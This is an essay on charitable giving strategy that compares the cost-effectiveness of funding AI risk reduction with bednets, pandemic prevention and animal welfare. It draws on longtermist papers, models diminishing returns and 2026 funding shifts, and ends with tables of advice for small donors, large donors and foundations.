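In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare AI safety with bednets that protect against malaria. They estimate that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, or one life for every $4,000.

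For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion. The number of lives this saves depends on how many people would live if there were no catastrophe, and they give three estimates of that number.

The first row of the table applies the paper's inputs to the 8 billion people alive today. The last column raises the risk from 0.1% to 5%, which is the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites.

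| Whose lives count | Lives saved per $100 for AI safety | Lead over bednets | Lead if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.008 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 10¹⁴ future people (humanity stays on Earth) | 100 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ future people | 1 million | 40 million | 2 billion |
| 10²⁴ future people | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

A donor who counts only people alive today should prefer bednets if the risk is 0.1% and AI safety if it is 5%. Counting all future generations favors AI safety in every row, by margins so large that the exact risk hardly affects the choice.

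An earlier estimate that counts only people alive today is less favourable to AI risk funding. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% over the century and estimated an average cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved. That is about 90 times the $100 per healthy year that Coefficient Giving now requires health grants to match, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). If the risk is 10% and the same spending reduces it by the same proportion, the cost falls to $920, which is still far too high to compete with those grants.

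The growth in AI risk spending has also made Greaves and MacAskill's figures out of date. They were writing when the field's largest funder spent less than $30 million a year on it. By the end of 2026, the field will have spent more than three times the $1 billion they imagined. If returns are logarithmic in accumulated spending, and total spending stood at about $180 million at the end of 2020, the next dollar now does about a sixth as much good as an average dollar of that $1 billion. The 16-fold lead for people alive today would shrink to about 2.5-fold. The 4,000-fold lead would still be about 600-fold, so the donor's choice in that case would stay the same.

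The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic explanation of why the two donors differ so much. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* summarises his point that the big difference is between peace and the first war for someone who counts only the present generation, but between the two wars for someone who counts all generations equally, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing.

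But bednets affect later generations too. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose work the same article discusses, put bednets and preventing extinction in the same category, because both work mainly by changing how many people live. A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren. If these descendants make later populations permanently larger, 0.025 lives per $100 is much too low for a donor who also counts future people.

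### When the future is shorter, or the rival also protects it

The enormous leads also require humanity to survive for a very long time after the present danger. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth almost a thousand. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century like this one. A higher risk gives a donor more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out sooner afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

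Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk, $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, and 10 billion people live in each century. On Thorstad's model, $100 then saves the equivalent of 5 lives, which is 200 times as good as spending it on bednets. If we instead assume 10¹⁴ future people and the same AI risk, it is 400,000 times as good.

The lead grows again if the danger is temporary. Thorstad gives the example of a 20% risk per century that later falls. If it falls to 1 in 10,000 after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the fall comes after 20 centuries, the same cut is worth about three centuries, and if it comes after 50, only a tenth of one. Thorstad thinks a lasting fall in risk probably won't happen. People who expect safe, very capable AI to bring other dangers under control have a reason to disagree, but they then rely on that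 prediction as well as the first.

For a donor who counts all generations, bednets may not be the best alternative to AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. By their numbers, AI safety is 5,000 times as good a use of money. This ratio depends on two rough guesses about risk and cost, but not on how many people the future holds, because that number multiplies the value of both options.

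The pandemic figures are also deliberately cautious. The $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and it pays for general health care, which isn't designed to prevent extinction. A grant aimed directly at engineered viruses could easily do hundreds of times better. So the same donor might reasonably believe that funding work on AI risk is thousands of times as good as funding bednets but only two or three times as good as funding the best work on pandemics, and the switching rule should use the smaller number.

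### How much money a large lead can justify

If AI risk funding really is 4,000 times as cost-effective as the best alternative, no plausible growth in spending will close the gap. If returns are logarithmic and spending on the alternative doubles, AI risk spending would have to grow 8,000-fold to close it, to almost $15 trillion a year, or about 15% of world output. Even if returns diminish faster, with an η of 1.5 for both causes, it would have to pass $900 billion a year.

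Society can't prioritize one cause without limit, though, and Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, ask where the limit lies. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most when we judge what to do now. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the usual argument for it concerns only how to spend the next dollar. Longtermism could hold today but stop holding once the world spent 2% of its income on reducing these risks, or it could still hold at more than 50%.

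To show how much depends on the starting lead, they imagine a world where money buys only present consumption and protection from existential risk, both with logarithmic returns. This world spends 0.001% of its income on protection, about $1 billion a year. The next dollar spent on protection does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year.

With logarithmic returns, that tenfold lead disappears when spending on protection grows tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. A dollar of protection is then worth the same as a dollar for someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone $500 a year would take about 4% of world income, 400 times the spending on protection. The best division of world income keeps this 400-to-1 ratio between personal income and protection, so protection gets slightly less than 0.25%, or about $250 billion a year. If the starting lead is 10,000-fold,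 the same calculation gives protection about 71% and leaves each person roughly $3,600 a year.

An individual donor should switch much earlier than this suggests. Greaves and Tarsney's best division gives everyone an equal income, so nobody is left living on $500, but a single donor can't bring that about. With a lead of 10, a dollar does more good given to the poorest people once the world spends $10 billion a year on protection, even though the world as a whole ought to spend 25 times as much. With a lead of 10,000, the switch comes at $10 trillion a year. Health programmes that do more good than cash would make the switch earlier still.

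Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists think the lead is 10 or less while others think it is 10,000 or more, and they think the evidence is consistent with both views. They also doubt that very high spending would mean a grim world in which most people work in safety laboratories and live on rice and beans. Once the specialised projects have enough money, the best remaining ways to reduce the risk may be better government and education, which people would want anyway.

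### The alternatives are changing too

Cuts to foreign aid have raised the value of some health grants. GiveWell researches health charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that about $50 million of GiveWell's grants in roughly the first half of 2026 went directly to urgent gaps the cuts had left, including in HIV treatment, malaria prevention and family planning.

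At the same time, much more private money is arriving. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's grants for people and farm animals together totaled just over $400 million in 2025, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

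This growth has reduced how much good the next dollar does, as changes in funders' bars show. GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, so the weakest grant it will make does three quarters as much good per dollar as before. Coefficient Giving halved its bar for health and wellbeing, so it will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, compared with $50 before.

These figures also give a rough estimate of η for health. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. If that growth is what lowered its bar by a quarter, η is about 0.3. If its bar later drops to 4.5, which Coefficient Giving considers roughly equal to its own new bar, η is about 0.7. Both numbers probably understate how fast returns diminish, because GiveWell's research team doubled in two years and could find more good projects, and the aid cuts created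 new ones. But they suggest that health can absorb money at least as well as AI risk can. One reason, according to Coefficient Giving, is that delivering more vaccines or nets is easier than expanding research or advocacy.

With these estimates, the switching rule gives no clear answer for 2026. A 3.3-fold rise in AI risk spending leaves a dollar spent on AI risk with 31–55% of its former value, while the two health bars imply that a dollar spent on health kept 50–75%. If a dollar did ten times as much good in AI risk as in health in 2025, it could do anywhere from about 4 to 11 times as much in 2026. The premise that other causes lose value more slowly than AI risk is plausible for this year, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

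It is also unclear whether health funding will rise or fall. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge, made in the hope that other donors will take over. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. If the surge ends and no other donors take over, a health dollar in 2028 could do more good than one does now.

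Bollard (2026), who runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme, reports in *The AI Windfall* that people newly rich from AI have also already given tens of millions of dollars to help farm animals in 2026. These sums are small compared with AI risk spending but large for animal charities. Their worldwide budget, he writes, is less than Americans spend on Halloween costumes for their pets. *The $120 million question* estimates that the four largest animal funds could absorb about $120 million more in a year. The same amount would raise AI risk spending by about 6%.

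The new money may be slower to reach Asia, which has about 80% of farmed vertebrates but has long received less of the movement's attention. Bollard also advises donors outside AI to make long commitments and keep some of their wealth out of AI shares, because their money will matter most if those shares crash.

### Whether to stay, leave or split the money

**Small donors have little left to add in AI.** The best argument for this view is that small donors lack information. Coefficient Giving has more than $1 billion to commit to AI this year and too few staff to assess grants. Someone with $2,000 and no contacts in the field will probably support a group that professionals have already funded, or one they have rejected for reasons the donor can't see. At Coefficient Giving's new funding bar, the same $2,000 buys about 20 years of healthy life, and GiveWell publishes the reasoning behind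 its grants.

A small gift has a small effect in any cause, and only the good done per dollar matters for the choice between causes. A weaker version of the argument, that $2,000 is too small to matter beside $1.85 billion, is therefore mistaken. Health also has large funders, though GiveWell says needs still far exceed what it expects to raise. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* argues that big international charities are best placed to absorb so much money quickly. A small donor who knows a good local clinic may therefore have an advantage in health, just as one who knows AI policy may find a campaign that the large funders can't support.

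One view is that AI risk still comes first. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalva called the $1 billion for GiveWell a bad decision because donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes should do far more good over ten years. The strongest version of this view is that, although returns are diminishing, AI risk started with a large lead over other causes, those causes are getting more crowded too, and the danger from AI is closer than it was. Success with AI might also help other causes. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health giving.

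But this view doesn't show that the $1 billion should have gone to AI. One reply to Dalva was that Coefficient Giving has much more to give, so the $1 billion may not have reduced its funding for AI. Its AI teams are also short of staff, and grants through GiveWell take very little of their time.

Dickens thinks some of the best work for animals may be work on AI, so even donors who care most about animals might have reason to fund it. He has become more worried that AI could do what people want and still be terrible for animals. He thinks, with low confidence, that a pause in AI development is the best way to handle such problems.

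**Donors should spread their money across causes.** Money spent on AI risk does anywhere from 0.3 times to 40 trillion times as much good as money spent on bednets, depending on whose lives count, and no experiment can settle whose lives should count. If a donor averages the possible multiples, the largest will always determine the choice. Even a one-in-a-million chance that 40 trillion is correct adds 40 million to the average, far more than any figure that counts only present people. Many find it unreasonable to let one improbable view decide everything and prefer to give each serious moral view a share of the budget, an approach called worldview diversification.

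Funders who have thought about this for years still disagree. On these grounds, Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, sees GiveWell's well-tested programmes as a modestly valuable addition to Coefficient Giving's riskier grants. His colleague Otis Reid thinks that comparing the two funding bars already accounts for that value. The drawback of spreading money across causes is that a donor who is confident about one will, by their own judgment, do less good with every dollar given to the others.

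**Short AI timelines weaken the case for other causes.** If AI transforms the world in five years, it may cure malaria, kill everyone or make today's plans irrelevant. The argument for funding nothing else is that these outcomes would lower d, the value the alternative keeps. This argument is much stronger against slow projects than against fast ones.

A bednet lasts about three years. If it does no good once transformative AI arrives, it keeps about 94% of its value given a 20% chance of arrival within five years, which is Ord's estimate, and about 82% given a 50% chance. If the yearly chance of arrival stays the same, a programme whose benefits all come in 20 years keeps 41% of its value under Ord's estimate and only 6% under the 50% estimate. A child saved by the net would also lose many years of life if AI later killed everyone, but a 10% chance of that reduces the expected benefit by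 at most a tenth.

Some problems may also persist after advanced AI arrives. Cheap artificial meat won't end factory farming if voters ban artificial meat or farmers use AI to raise more animals at lower cost. AI could even make other work more urgent, for example by giving more people the knowledge to build biological weapons. Because advanced AI may arrive soon, Coefficient Giving is spending its health money faster, which makes sense if the poorest people need help most before AI makes the world richer.

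### Small donors, large donors and foundations

The practical advice depends on how much a donor has to give, as well as on which view they hold.

| View | Small donor | Large donor | Foundation planning several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small donors add little in AI | Choose health or animals, unless they know of a specific gap in AI | Pay for expert advice and fund whole AI projects | Hire more grantmakers, and tell small donors which gaps it can't fill |
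| AI risk comes first | Give everything to the best AI group they can find | Give mostly to AI, and check whether their own gifts are filling the best gaps | Keep AI's share high until its weakest AI grant does less good than a grant elsewhere |
| Spread the money | Split each year's gift, or choose a different cause each year | Set a share for each moral view | Give each view a budget, and let it save or trade money with the others |
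| Short timelines undercut other causes | Outside AI, choose charities that deliver within a few years | Do the same, and give sooner | Bring health spending forward and cut programmes with distant benefits |

Large funders have a reason to split their money even without moral doubts, because their own grants reduce the value of the next dollar. Suppose other donors spend $1 billion a year on AI risk and $1 billion on an alternative, returns are logarithmic, and the next dollar for AI risk does twice as much good as the next dollar for the alternative. Someone with $2,000 does the most good by giving it all to AI risk, while a foundation with $2 billion does the most good by giving about $1.67 billion to AI risk and $0.33 billion to the alternative, since at those levels the last dollar does equal good in both.

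If other donors' AI spending then rises to $3 billion and nothing else changes, the foundation should shift moderately, dividing its next $2 billion equally between the two causes. The small donor should switch completely to the alternative, where the next dollar now does 1.5 times as much good.

A foundation can't rebuild its programmes every time the estimates change, because charities need notice before they hire or dismiss people. It could promise its best AI grantees three years of support, leave part of the budget unassigned, and allocate that part each year by comparing the weakest grants it made in each cause. It should also keep a reserve in case AI shares crash.
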